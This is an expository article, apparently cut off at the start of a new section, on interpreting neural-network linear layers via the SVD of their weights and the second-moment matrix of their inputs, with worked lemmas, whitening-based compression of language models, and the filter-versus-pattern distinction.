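# Interpreting neural network layers through the singular vectors of their weights and the covariance of their inputs

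## Linear layers, singular vectors and input statistics

A neural network is a chain of numerical operations whose adjustable numbers, the weights, come from training on data. Most of those weights belong to linear layers. A linear layer takes in a list of numbers, the input vector x, and returns another list,

y = Wx + b,

where W is a matrix of weights and b, the bias, is a fixed vector. Each output number is a weighted sum of all the input numbers plus a constant. In a large language model both lists can run to thousands of entries, which gives W millions, and nobody learns much about a layer by reading them one at a time.

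One way to interpret W is to combine its singular value decomposition (SVD) with the second-moment matrix of the layer's inputs. The SVD breaks W into separate operations, each of which measures the input along one direction and produces output along another. The second-moment matrix records how strongly each input direction occurs in the data, which is needed because W determines what the layer would do to any input but not which inputs it receives.

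We can mostly ignore the bias b, because a constant offset has no effect on how the output varies with the input. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) also notes that a network with biases can be rewritten as an equivalent one without them, by adding an input coordinate that always equals one and making b an extra column of the weight matrix.

### What "responds to" can mean

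Researchers often say that a neuron or a layer responds to edges, or to French text. For a linear layer, "responds to" has at least three meanings, which may identify different inputs.

It can mean amplification. Among inputs of the same length, those along a certain direction give the longest output, and that direction depends only on W. Because the layer is linear, a small change of input along that direction also moves the output furthest. *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning* starts its analysis of linear networks from this kind of sensitivity, expresses it through the singular values of W, and then connects those values to the statistics of the images.

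It can also mean the variation in real inputs that accounts for most of the layer's output. A layer may multiply some direction by a large factor, but if the inputs hardly vary in that direction, it contributes little to the output. This meaning depends on the data as well as the weights.

Activations are the vectors that a network computes on its way from input to output. A *feature* is usually a direction, or small set of directions, in activation space that represents something the network uses. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses the word a little more narrowly, for human-interpretable properties of the input. That definition could leave out directions that the network uses but nobody has a name for. Unlike singular vectors, features don't have to be orthogonal. A network can represent more features than its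 activations have dimensions, which is called superposition, and then no orthogonal set of directions can match them all.

*Neural network interpretation using descrambler groups* explicitly assumes that every layer has a linear, invertible transformation P that puts the layer's output into a form clear to a competent human. It favours rotations as candidates for P. Someone still has to choose the measure of clarity used to find P, so no formula identifies the concept by itself.

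### The SVD as reading and writing

The simplest nonzero matrix has the form σuvᵀ, where u and v are unit vectors and σ is a positive number. Given an input x, it computes the dot product vᵀx, which measures how far x extends along v, and outputs u scaled by σvᵀx. People usually describe this as reading along v and writing along u.

One such operation cannot reproduce a general weight matrix, but a sum of them can. *Some ML-Related Math I Now Understand Better*, a short explanatory post, arrives at the SVD by listing what one would want from the sum: all the reading directions at right angles to one another, so that no two terms read the same thing; the same for the writing directions; and as few terms as possible. Every matrix has a decomposition that meets all of these conditions:

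W = U S Vᵀ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Wx = σ₁(v₁ᵀx)u₁ + σ₂(v₂ᵀx)u₂ + … + σᵣ(vᵣᵀx)uᵣ

The columns of V are the right singular vectors, or read directions, and the columns of U are the left singular vectors, or write directions. The singular values σ, here also called gains, are never negative and by convention are ordered from largest to smallest. The number r of non-zero gains is the rank of W, and an input orthogonal to all r corresponding read directions produces zero output.

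This settles the question about amplification. Since the write directions are orthonormal, Pythagoras gives the squared length of the output as

‖Wx‖² = σ₁²(v₁ᵀx)² + σ₂²(v₂ᵀx)² + … + σᵣ²(vᵣᵀx)².

For an input x of length one, the squared projections (vᵢᵀx)² add up to at most one. The squared length of the output, Σᵢ σᵢ²(vᵢᵀx)², therefore cannot exceed σ₁², and it reaches σ₁² when x = v₁. So the layer amplifies v₁ most, by a factor of σ₁.

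Descrambling looks for a rotation P that makes a linear layer's output easier to look at. Any rotation of the output turns W into PW = (PU) S Vᵀ, which rotates the write directions but leaves the read directions and the gains unchanged.

Eigenvectors cannot replace singular vectors for describing a layer in general. An eigenvector is a vector that a matrix only stretches or flips, Wx = λx, so the input and output must be in the same space. A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs therefore has no eigenvectors. Even when a matrix is square, its eigenvalues can be misleading. The matrix with rows (0, 2) and (0, 0) doubles the second coordinate of its input and puts the result in the first coordinate of its output. The SVD describes this exactly, with σ = 2, v = (0, 1) and u = (1, 0), but both eigenvalues are zero, which would suggest that the layer does nothing.

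The eigendecomposition and SVD of a symmetric matrix agree up to sign, with each write direction u lying along the same line as its read direction v. As Feucht (2026) points out in *Covariance, Whitening, and the SVD*, singular values, unlike eigenvalues, cannot be negative, so the minus sign of a negative eigenvalue moves into one of the vectors and u = −v. For any matrix W, the read directions are eigenvectors of the symmetric matrix WᵀW, whose eigenvalues are the squared gains.

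### Arbitrary signs and swapped names

The SVD determines each pair of singular vectors u and v only up to a common sign, because (−u)(−v)ᵀ = uvᵀ. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, describe the sign that software returns as an arbitrary by-product of the numerical computation. In their tests, two standard MATLAB routines run on the same small matrix returned opposite signs for the first three pairs. A table of drinking habits, life expectancy and heart disease in ten countries had only positive entries, but its computed first right singular vector had only negative ones. They also computed "eigenfaces", the main directions of variation in a set of face photographs, from random samples of 200 out of 265 images. The second eigenface, and sometimes the third, changed sign between runs, so that it looked like a photographic negative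 of the earlier result.

Bro and colleagues resolve the sign ambiguity by choosing the sign for which the singular vector points the same way as most of the data. This works when the data lean to one side, but when they spread evenly around zero, the sign is still arbitrary, as Bro and colleagues acknowledge. For a linear layer, this means that both ends of a read direction matter equally. An input along v makes the layer write σu and an input along −v makes it write −σu, so a label based only on inputs at one end describes half of what the direction does.

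Ties between gains cause more trouble than signs. If σ₁ = σ₂, rotating v₁ and v₂ together, with the matching rotation of u₁ and u₂, gives an equally valid SVD. Near-ties are almost as bad. The first read direction of diag(1.001, 1) is the first axis, but that of diag(1, 1.001) is the second, so changing the weights by one thousandth turns the vector by 90 degrees. The PyTorch documentation warns that U and V are neither unique nor continuous in the matrix, and that different hardware and software may return different ones. The closer a singular vector's gain is to the neighbouring gains, the less stable any label on that vector is. When several gains nearly coincide, it is safer to interpret the space their vectors span.

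The terms "left" and "right" can also cause confusion, because their roles depend on how the layer is written. Elhage and colleagues write a layer as Wx, with x a column, so the right singular vectors are the read directions. Ferrando and colleagues write xW, with x a row. Their matrix for the same layer is the transpose, and since the transpose of U S Vᵀ is V S Uᵀ, the read directions are now the left singular vectors. A read direction must have as many entries as the input, so the matrix's shape is often enough to identify the read side. If the matrix is square, one has to check which side the input multiplies. Everything below uses columns.

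### The input second-moment matrix

To find how much of a direction v the data contain, take the dot product vᵀx for each input, square it and average. With E for the average over the data,

E[(vᵀx)²] = vᵀ E[xxᵀ] v = vᵀCv, where C = E[xxᵀ].

C is the input second-moment matrix, or autocorrelation matrix. Its diagonal entries are the mean squares of the input coordinates, and its off-diagonal entries show which coordinates tend to be large together. The *energy* of the inputs along v is vᵀCv. Inputs are *isotropic* when C is a multiple of the identity matrix, which means they have the same energy in every direction.

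C is close kin to the covariance matrix, which has the same form except that one first subtracts the mean input μ. The two differ by a single term:

C = covariance + μμᵀ.

The covariance and the uncentred matrix C are equal when the mean input is zero, but they can be very different when the mean is large. For example, if two uncorrelated inputs each have variance 1 and their means are 10 and 0, the covariance is the identity, which is isotropic, whereas C = diag(101, 1), with almost all the energy along the mean. Covariance is the right choice for studying what makes outputs differ from one another, and C for studying how large they are. Papers do not always specify which one they use. Feucht gives the example of ROME, a method for editing facts stored in a language model, which uses a matrix KKᵀ built from about 100,000 sampled activation vectors. This matrix is an uncentred covariance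 up to a constant factor.

The eigenvectors of the covariance matrix are the *principal components* of the data. The first is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all those before it. Feucht illustrates this with random points in two dimensions, drawn from a distribution with variances 0.9 and 3.5 and covariance −0.8. The eigenvalues of that matrix are about 3.73 and 0.67, so a single tilted axis accounts for about 85 per cent of the variance. If the mean is not zero, the eigenvectors of C are uncentred principal components, and the first may mainly reflect the direction of the mean.

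The singular vectors of weights are easy to confuse with those of activations. A common way to compute principal components is to stack the activations into a large matrix and take its SVD, which also produces singular vectors. Feucht begins by cautioning that the two SVDs apply the same algorithm to different objects, and nothing guarantees any connection between the results. A weight matrix can have full rank, with substantial gain in every direction, while the activations that enter it lie close to a low-dimensional subspace. The inputs then have almost no component in many of the directions the matrix responds to.

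### A layer where gain and output disagree

Two dimensions are enough to see the conflict. Let

W = diag(3, 1) and C = diag(1, 25).

The layer triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged. The inputs have a mean square of 1 on the first axis and 25 on the second, so a typical input is about five times as large on the second axis as on the first.

The SVD of W ranks the first axis highest, with a gain of 3 against 1 for the second, and among inputs of length one, (1, 0) gives the longest output. On real data, the output energy along each axis is the squared gain times the input energy, which is 3² × 1 = 9 on the first axis and 1² × 25 = 25 on the second. About 74 per cent of the output energy therefore comes through the second axis, which the SVD of the weights ranks last.

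If the inputs were isotropic, ranking the axes by gain and by output energy would give the same order. In this example, the second axis ranks first by output energy once it has more than nine times the input energy of the first. The data-weighted SVD accounts for this by decomposing W C^(1/2) instead of W. Here W C^(1/2) = diag(3, 5), so the second axis ranks first.

Neither ranking determines which axis a person would name. If the first coordinate were the presence of a vertical edge and the second were the overall brightness of an image, many people would call the layer an edge detector, and the large gain on the first coordinate would support that description. But brightness would be a better predictor of the size of the output.

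### The linear parts of a transformer

Much of the evidence on trained networks comes from transformers, the architecture behind present-day language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each, the *residual stream*. Every component reads from that vector and adds its result back. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) writes the update for one layer as

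new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output.

In the sequential design that Ferrando and colleagues describe, the MLP reads the stream after attention has added to it. Elhage and colleagues say the stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and up to tens of thousands in large ones. They also stress that its coordinates have no special status, since the model behaves the same if the stream is rotated and every matrix that reads from or writes to it is rotated to match. Singular vectors are appealing partly because they rotate with the stream and so do not depend on the choice of axes.

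The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) processes each token separately. An input matrix W_in maps the token's vector x in the stream to a vector that is typically four times as long. A nonlinear function g then acts on each entry, and an output matrix W_out maps the result back to the stream, so the MLP computes W_out g(W_in x). Attention moves information between tokens through several parallel heads. Each head has an OV matrix, W_O W_V, which determines what it copies, and a QK matrix, W_QᵀW_K, which determines how strongly one token attends to another.

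| Matrix | What it produces | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| MLP input, W_in | one number per neuron | a nonlinearity acts on each number |
| MLP output, W_out | a vector in the stream | addition to the stream |
| OV, W_O W_V | the content that a head copies from a token | averaging with the attention weights, then addition |
| QK, W_QᵀW_K | a score for a pair of tokens | softmax, which turns scores into attention weights |
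| Unembedding, W_U | a score for every token in the vocabulary | softmax, which turns scores into probabilities |

W_out and the OV matrix best fit the picture of reading and writing, because their outputs reach the stream without passing through an element-wise function. A head's OV matrix also has low rank. It passes through an inner space, often of 64 or 128 dimensions, so it has at most that many non-zero singular values, however wide the stream is. The QK matrix fits less well because it takes two inputs, one from each token, and returns a single score. Both of its sets of singular vectors are therefore read directions, and it has no write directions. W_in fits less well because its output goes through a nonlinearity. Ferrando and colleagues explain that an element-wise function ties the computation to individual neurons, so the basis can't be rotated freely as it can in a purely linear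 network.

The stream passes through layer normalisation before reaching most of these matrices. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of a vector's entries from each entry, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset, which one can fold into the matrix that follows. Only the division is nonlinear, because the divisor depends on the input. Llama 2 and other recent models use a variant, RMSNorm, that skips the subtraction.

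Normalisation fixes the total energy of the inputs, but that energy can still be spread very unevenly across directions. Each normalised vector in a d-dimensional stream has squared length d, ignoring a small constant that implementations add for numerical stability, so the diagonal entries of C sum to d. If normalisation also subtracts the mean of each vector's entries, those entries sum to zero. The direction (1, 1, …, 1) then carries no energy, so the next matrix's gain along it has no effect on the output.

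## How weights and inputs together decide what a linear layer passes on

From W and C alone one can work out which output directions a linear layer uses on its data, how much energy goes to each, and which parts of the layer one could drop at least cost. Four short lemmas cover this for a fixed layer y = Wx. One small layer serves as the example throughout:

W = diag(2, 1), C = [[1, 2], [2, 9]],

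where the inner brackets hold the rows of C. The layer doubles the first coordinate and leaves the second alone. The inputs carry nine times as much energy on the second axis as on the first, and the off-diagonal 2 means that the two coordinates tend to be large together. Because of that correlation, the directions that matter lie between the axes.

### The longest output and the output energy

*Lemma 1. Among inputs of length one, the top read direction v₁ gives the longest output, which has length σ₁.*

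This follows from the formula for ‖Wx‖² in the previous section. The formula also implies that only v₁ and −v₁ reach the maximum when σ₁ > σ₂. Among unit inputs at right angles to v₁, v₂ gives the longest output. In the example, v₁ = (1, 0) and the longest output has length 2.

*Lemma 2. The output second-moment matrix is WCWᵀ. If C = cI, the output's principal directions are the write directions of W, and uᵢ carries energy cσᵢ².*

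Since W is constant, E[yyᵀ] = E[Wx xᵀWᵀ] = WCWᵀ. Substituting C = cI and W = U S Vᵀ gives c U S² Uᵀ, an eigendecomposition whose eigenvectors are the write directions.

If the example's inputs were isotropic with unit energy, the output second moment would be diag(4, 1), and the first axis would carry 80 per cent of the output energy. With the actual C it is

WCWᵀ = [[4, 4], [4, 9]].

The total output energy is the sum of the diagonal, 13. The eigenvalues are about 11.22 and 1.78. The eigenvector for the larger one is (0.485, 0.875), so this direction carries 86 per cent of the output energy. W's top write direction, (1, 0), carries 4 out of 13, or 31 per cent.

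*Lemma 3. For any C, the output's principal directions are the left singular vectors of WC^(1/2), and their energies are the squared singular values.*

The output second moment factors as WCWᵀ = (WC^(1/2))(WC^(1/2))ᵀ, where C^(1/2) is the symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalues whose square is C. The left singular vectors of any matrix A are the eigenvectors of AAᵀ, so the left singular vectors of WC^(1/2) are the eigenvectors of WCWᵀ. The data-weighted SVD is the SVD of WC^(1/2), and we mark its parts with a tilde. In the example, its top write direction is ũ₁ = (0.485, 0.875), with singular value σ̃₁ = 3.35.

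The right singular vectors ṽ need more care because they are in whitened coordinates, not input coordinates. Any square matrix R with RRᵀ = C gives the same left singular vectors and singular values as C^(1/2), but the right singular vectors depend on the choice of R. Feucht lists three common choices: the triangular Cholesky factor, a factor built from the principal components (PCA whitening), and C^(1/2) itself (ZCA whitening). These differ by a rotation, which also rotates the right singular vectors. In the example, ṽ₁ is (0.38, 0.92) with C^(1/2) and (0.81, 0.58) with the Cholesky factor, a difference of more than 30 degrees for the same layer and data. ṽ₁ therefore has to be converted back to input coordinates before it can be meaningfully labeled.

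### The best map of lower rank

We can approximate W with a matrix of lower rank k by keeping only the k terms of its SVD with the largest gains. By the Eckart–Young theorem, no rank-k matrix M is closer to W than this truncated SVD in the Frobenius norm ‖W − M‖_F, the square root of the sum of squared differences between entries. But a small change in the weights can still make a large change in the outputs.

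*Lemma 4. Suppose C is invertible. Among all maps M of rank at most k, the average squared output error E‖Wx − Mx‖² is smallest when M is the rank-k truncated SVD of WC^(1/2), multiplied on the right by C^(−1/2). The remaining error is the sum of the discarded σ̃ᵢ².*

To prove it, write the error as

E‖(W − M)x‖² = trace((W − M)C(W − M)ᵀ) = ‖WC^(1/2) − MC^(1/2)‖²_F.

Multiplying by an invertible matrix does not change rank, so as M ranges over the maps of rank at most k, MC^(1/2) ranges over all matrices of rank at most k. The Eckart–Young theorem gives the best of these, and multiplying that matrix on the right by C^(−1/2) recovers M.

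*COALA* (Parkina and Rakhuba, 2025) proves a version that needs no matrix inverse. If Ũₖ holds the top k principal directions of the output, then M = ŨₖŨₖᵀW reaches the same minimum, even when C is singular. The best rank-k layer computes the full output and keeps only the part along the k directions where the output has the most energy.

Plain truncation turns the example layer into diag(2, 0). This discards the whole second coordinate and leaves an error of 9 out of a total energy of 13. Lemma 4 gives

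M = ũ₁ũ₁ᵀW = [[0.470, 0.424], [0.848, 0.765]],

with an error of 1.78. As a copy of W this matrix is the worse of the two, since its entries differ from W's by about 3.3 in summed squares, against 1 for plain truncation. It is better only on the inputs that actually occur.

Isotropic inputs are the only ones for which plain truncation is optimal for every W and k. With other inputs, it can still happen to be optimal for a particular layer, for instance if the read directions of W are principal directions of the inputs and the data do not reverse the order of the gains. How close trained layers come to this is an empirical question.

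### Whitening in language-model compression

People who compress language models have tested the difference at scale, because replacing a large matrix with two thin ones saves memory and computation. *DRONE* (Chen, Yu and colleagues) notes that BERT's weight matrices are not close to low rank, so ordinary factorisations compress them poorly, and it weights the approximation error by the data instead. *SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) collects a layer's inputs as the columns of a matrix X, finds a Cholesky factor R with RRᵀ = XXᵀ, truncates the SVD of WR, and multiplies by R⁻¹. Since XXᵀ is C times the number of inputs, this is Lemma 4. *Different Prompts, Different Ranks* (Zhu, Mi and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure as widely adopted.

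Wang and colleagues removed 20 per cent of LLaMA-7B's parameters and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next tokens the model is choosing among. A lower perplexity is better.

| Version of LLaMA-7B | WikiText-2 | PTB | C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 5.68 | 8.35 | 7.34 |
| Plain truncated SVD | 20,061 | 20,306 | 18,800 |
| Each input coordinate rescaled first (ASVD) | 11.14 | 16.55 | 15.93 |
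| Full whitening (SVD-LLM) | 7.94 | 16.22 | 15.84 |

Plain truncation destroys the model. The method also readjusts the remaining weights, but only at 40 per cent compression and above, so whitening accounts for the result in the last row.

How much the correlations in C matter is less clear. ASVD, an earlier method, multiplies each column of W by the mean absolute value of the matching input coordinate, which corrects for unequal scales but ignores correlations. This alone recovers nearly all of the loss. Full whitening does clearly better on WikiText-2, but Wang and colleagues drew the 256 samples for estimating C from that corpus, and on the other two corpora the gap is 2 per cent or less. The example layer is similar. If its inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, ASVD scales the axes by 1 and 3, keeps the second, and leaves an error of 4, compared with 9 for plain truncation and 1.78 for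 full whitening. Wang and colleagues also show that ASVD's singular values don't reliably rank terms by the error that dropping them causes. In one illustration, dropping a singular value of 0.1 causes an output error of 1.1, while dropping one of 0.9 causes an error of 0.7. After full whitening, the error from dropping a term equals its singular value.

How badly plain truncation fails also depends on the model. At the same compression, perplexity on WikiText-2 falls from 20,061 for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA to 946 at 13 billion, 54 at 30 billion and 11.27 at 65 billion, so I would not treat the 7B result as typical of every network.

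Lemma 4 covers one layer and one set of inputs, and both restrictions matter in compression. Compressing earlier layers changes the inputs that a later layer receives. *AA-SVD* (2026) extends the closed form to this case by whitening the new inputs while still approximating the layer's original outputs. A small output error in one layer also does not guarantee a small error in the model's predictions, so *Zero Sum SVD* (2026) ranks the whitened singular values by their estimated effect on the final loss.

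Zhu and colleagues compressed LLaMA-7B with C estimated from one dataset and tested it on others. Performance consistently dropped when the datasets differed, and it dropped most when C came from a specialised corpus such as the mathematics questions of MathQA. The leading components were important on every dataset, but the importance of lower-ranked ones varied a great deal. This suggests that a claim about a leading data-weighted direction has a fair chance of holding on other text, but that a claim about the fortieth should be stated with the dataset used to estimate C.

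### Filters and patterns

Choose an output direction u. The output along it is uᵀWx = (Wᵀu)ᵀx, so the layer obtains this number by taking the dot product of the input with Wᵀu. That vector is the *filter*. The *pattern* is

CWᵀu = E[x (uᵀWx)],

the average of the inputs, each weighted by the output it produces. The two point the same way when the inputs are isotropic, and otherwise they usually do not. In the example, with u = ũ₁, the filter points along (0.74, 0.67) and the pattern along (0.27, 0.96), about 32 degrees apart.

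The distinction comes from brain imaging. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) warned researchers who trained classifiers on brain recordings against assuming that the channels with large weights carried the signal. Their simplest counterexample has two channels. The first records a signal plus a disturbance such as the heartbeat, x₁ = s + d, and the second records only the disturbance, x₂ = d. Subtracting x₂ from x₁ recovers s, so the filter is (1, −1), which gives both channels equally large weights even though the second contains no signal. If s and d are uncorrelated, multiplying the filter by the channels' covariance matrix gives a multiple of (1, 0), which correctly shows the signal only in the first channel.

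In a second example, two classes of data differ only in their means on the first channel, and the noise on the two channels is negatively correlated. The optimal classifier gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The second channel's correlation with the class label is only 0.04, but using it to cancel noise raises the correlation of the classifier's output with the label to 0.92, from 0.83 for the first channel alone. Haufe and colleagues explain that a filter both amplifies the signal and suppresses everything else, and that neither the size nor the sign of a single weight shows which of the two it contributes to.

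They distinguish *backward models*, which compute a hidden quantity from the data, from *forward models*, which express the data as hidden quantities times patterns, plus noise. For a backward model that computes Wx, they prove that exactly one forward model has noise uncorrelated with the outputs, and its matrix of patterns is

A = CWᵀ(WCWᵀ)⁻¹,

with the data centred. For a single output, or for several uncorrelated ones, A reduces to CWᵀ up to the scale of each column. Parts of this are older. Haufe and colleagues credit Parra and colleagues (2005) with obtaining the same A by regressing the data on the outputs, and Hyvärinen and colleagues (2009) with the covariance form, in work on images. Neuroimaging studies still use the conversion: *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* applies it to a model that predicts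 behaviour from brain connectivity.

The data-weighted SVD gives both the filter and the pattern for ũ₁. Up to a positive factor, the filter is C^(−1/2)ṽ₁ and the pattern is C^(1/2)ṽ₁, where ṽ₁ is the whitened vector. Neither depends on the choice of square root of C. An input along the pattern produces an output exactly along ũ₁, because W(CWᵀũ₁) = σ̃₁²ũ₁, but an input along the filter generally does not. In the example, a unit step along the filter moves the output by 1.31 along ũ₁ and by 0.97 along the other principal direction, while a unit step along the pattern moves it by 1.10 along ũ₁ and does not move it along the other.

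Lemma 1 compares inputs of equal length, which is a little artificial if inputs of that length are common in one direction and very rare in another. We can instead compare inputs with the same value of xᵀC⁻¹x, which are equally probable if the data are zero-mean Gaussian. Writing x = C^(1/2)z fixes the length of z, and Lemma 1 applied to WC^(1/2) gives z = ṽ₁, so the longest output now comes from the pattern. In the example, the longest output with xᵀC⁻¹x = 1 has length 3.35, while an equally probable input along (1, 0), the direction with the largest gain, gives an output of length only 1.49.

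| Question | Vector | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Which input gives the longest output for its length? | v₁, from the SVD of W | (1, 0) |
| Along which direction do real outputs have most energy? | ũ₁, from the data-weighted SVD | (0.485, 0.875) |
| What does the layer measure to set its output along ũ₁? | the filter, Wᵀũ₁ | (0.74, 0.67) |
| What do inputs look like when that output is large? | the pattern, CWᵀũ₁ | (0.27, 0.96) |

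The filter gives the direction in which the smallest input change produces a given change in the output along ũ₁, while the pattern is usually better for naming the inputs that drive that output. But the pattern describes correlation, so it can include coordinates that have no effect on the output. In the example layer, the first output is 2x₁ and its filter is (1, 0). Its pattern points along (1, 2), mostly in the second coordinate, even though changing that coordinate alone doesn't change this output. Haufe and colleagues add that if the direction u doesn't correspond to anything in particular, neither does its pattern.

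Unlike ordinary singular vectors, data-weighted directions can have filters that are not at right angles to each other, even though the ũᵢ are. In the example, the filters are about 58 degrees apart. *SVD-Surgeon* (2026) notes the same asymmetry in compressed models, where the output-side factor stays orthonormal but the input-side factor does not once the whitening is undone. The filters' measurements are still uncorrelated if the data is centred, and each filter is at right angles to every other direction's pattern.

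### Near-ties and mixing

When a matrix changes, singular vectors with nearly equal singular values turn by an amount that depends on the size of the change relative to the gap between those values. For example, adding a small number ε to both off-diagonal entries of the matrix diag(1 + g, 1) turns its top eigenvector by half the angle whose tangent is 2ε/g. The eigenvector turns by about half a degree if ε is a hundredth of the gap g, and by 32 degrees if ε equals g. As ε grows further, the angle approaches 45 degrees, where the eigenvector is an equal mix of the two original ones.

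Davis and Kahan proved the general bound in 1970. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that is easier to apply, because its gap involves the eigenvalues of only one of the two matrices. If a symmetric matrix changes by E, the angle θ between an old eigenvector and the corresponding new one satisfies

sin θ ≤ 2‖E‖ / (distance to the nearest other eigenvalue),

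where ‖E‖ is the largest singular value of E. In the example, the eigenvalues of the output second moment are 9.43 apart, so an estimation error of size 0.5 can turn ũ₁ by at most about 6 degrees. With a gap of 1 the same error would make the right-hand side equal to one, and the bound would allow any angle at all.

Yu and colleagues prove a similar bound for left and right singular vectors, with the gap between squared singular values in the denominator. They also treat blocks of neighbouring vectors, for which only the gaps at the block's edges matter. With eigenvalues of 10, 9.99 and 1, therefore, the first two eigenvectors are almost undetermined individually, but the plane they span is stable.

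The relevant gaps depend on which SVD one uses. Our W has well-separated gains of 2 and 1, but if C were diag(1, 4), both output axes would have energy 4 and the data-weighted directions would be arbitrary. Conversely, if W is a pure rotation, all its gains equal one and the directions in its own SVD are arbitrary, but the data-weighted SVD can still be well determined because the rotation maps the inputs' principal directions to the output.

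A near-tie does little harm in compression, since dropping either of two directions with almost equal energy adds almost the same error. The compressed matrix can still change a lot depending on which one is dropped, and Parkina and Rakhuba's bound on that change has the gap at the cut-off in its denominator. This change is the main problem for someone labelling directions. One quick check is to estimate C separately from two halves of the data and see which vectors or spans stay the same.

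### Centring and large means

The lemmas also hold if we replace C with the covariance matrix and the outputs with their deviations from the mean output, but the results can differ. If the example's inputs have mean (0, 2), their covariance is [[1, 2], [2, 5]], and the top direction of output variation is (0.66, 0.75), whereas the top direction of output energy was (0.485, 0.875).

In real networks, the mean is often large enough to largely determine the first principal direction of uncentred data. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) compares the mean with this direction in several models that turn sentences into vectors. For the four models with large means, the two match to four decimal places. The exception is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, where the squared length of the mean is only about 1.5 times the largest eigenvalue of the covariance. After centring, the first principal direction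 is almost at right angles to the mean.

Representations inside language models also have a large mean. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averages the representations of each token type in GPT-2 and Gemma-2, then measures how far these averages lie from their common centre. In GPT-2, the centre's length grows from 35 to 379 across the layers. The ratio of the typical distance to this length falls from about 0.8 in the early and middle layers to 0.3 at the last, where the centre accounts for up to 92 per cent of the averages' total squared length. The share would be lower for individual tokens, which vary more than their averages. In Gemma-2, the ratio settles at about 0.6 to 0.7 in the deeper layers. *The Curse and Blessing of Mean Bias in FP4-Quantized LLM Training* (2026) finds one very large singular value in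 a language model's activations, with a singular vector close to the mean, in both layer 0 and layer 27. In layer 0 it is already visible after 10,000 training steps and is stronger after 170,000. Layer normalisation does not remove this mean, because it averages over the entries of each vector and not over tokens.

Centring will not help if a few extreme tokens cause the dominance. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) analyses how one enormous activation on the first token can dominate the top singular value of the activation matrix. If one vector m among n inputs is far larger than the rest, it contributes mmᵀ/n to C, and subtracting the mean removes only 1/n of that contribution. One has to leave the token out or analyse it separately.

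The choice between the covariance and the uncentred matrix C depends on the purpose. For patterns, the covariance is the natural choice, since Haufe and colleagues assume centred data and the question is what varies with the output. For compression, the choice depends on the bias. If the compressed layer can have a new bias, b + (W − M)μ cancels the average error exactly. Only the covariance then matters, and there is no reason to use any of the limited rank to capture the mean. If the bias must stay as it is, the mean error counts and C is correct. Wen, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Direction or Magnitude?*, deliberately leave activations uncentred when they choose input directions for a lightweight fine-tuning method, because they want the directions that capture the most total input energy, which are the top eigenvectors of C.

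### Estimating C and avoiding its inverse

C is easy to collect by running the network on sample data and summing the products xxᵀ. Only the sum is stored, so storage depends on the layer's width, not the number of tokens. *AA-SVD* uses 256 samples of 2,048 tokens, over half a million input vectors, and shares one matrix among layers that receive the same input.

An estimate of the input covariance C from n inputs has rank at most n, so with fewer inputs than dimensions it is always singular and cannot be inverted. Even with plenty of data, some directions may have almost no energy, and Feucht suggests treating their tiny singular values as zero. By contrast, C^(−1/2) multiplies a direction with energy λ by 1/√λ, which magnifies noise in the directions where the data are least informative.

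Rounding errors make this worse. *SVD-LLM V2* (2025) finds that the Cholesky version loses more accuracy in practice than the theory predicts, attributes this to the instability of factoring a large XXᵀ, and uses an SVD of the same matrix instead. Parkina and Rakhuba tested both methods on a query matrix in LLaMA3-1B against a high-precision reference, and both had large errors regardless of rank. They trace these errors to forming XXᵀ, which squares the singular values of X. Single-precision numbers hold about seven digits, so a direction roughly 3,000 times weaker than the strongest one can disappear in rounding. Their method takes a QR decomposition of the data, in chunks if the data do not fit in memory, and never forms XXᵀ or inverts a matrix.

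Most interpretive work needs no inverse either. The directions ũᵢ can be computed from WCWᵀ or, with less numerical error, as the left singular vectors of WX. Multiplying ũᵢ by Wᵀ gives the filter, and multiplying the filter by C gives the pattern. Only the textbook formula for the low-rank map uses an inverse, and ŨₖŨₖᵀW can replace it. If C is singular, the best map is not unique, because any choice of how M maps inputs that never occur leaves the error unchanged. *Data-Aware Low-Rank Compression for Large NLP Models*, the appendix to *DRONE*, derives a closed-form optimum that also covers this case.

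The other common remedy is to replace C with C + λI, where λ is small, as *Zero Sum SVD* does. Parkina and Rakhuba show that this adds a penalty of λ‖W − M‖²_F to the low-rank problem, so the solution has to stay close to the weights as well as to the outputs. They set λ separately for each layer because the sizes of weights and inputs differ greatly across layers. The choice of λ also affects the interpretation, since a very large λ brings back the plain SVD of W. In the example, adding 5/3 to both diagonal entries of C turns the top output direction from (0.485, 0.875) to (0.71, 0.71). As λ grows further, this direction approaches (1, 0), the top output direction of W alone.

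## What training a linear network puts into its singular vectors

The lemmas above hold for every matrix W, even a random one. Singular vectors are only worth naming if training has tied them to the task, and for linear networks we can work out when this happens. In this section, y is the target output for the input x, and Wx is the layer's actual output.

### The regression solution

Suppose training minimises the average squared error E‖y − Wx‖². At the minimum,

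WC = Σyx, where Σyx = E[yxᵀ].

Each entry of Σyx, the *input–output correlation matrix*, is the average product of one target coordinate and one input coordinate. If C is invertible, the solution is W = ΣyxC⁻¹, as in ordinary linear regression.

For an output direction u, the pattern CWᵀu is now Σyxᵀu = E[x(uᵀy)]. The data therefore determine the patterns directly, and regression multiplies them by C⁻¹ to get the filters Wᵀu. When C = I, the top read direction of W is the input direction that covaries most strongly with the targets. With other inputs, C⁻¹ can give a large gain to a direction along which the inputs vary little, if that direction helps predict the targets.

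### What a bottleneck keeps

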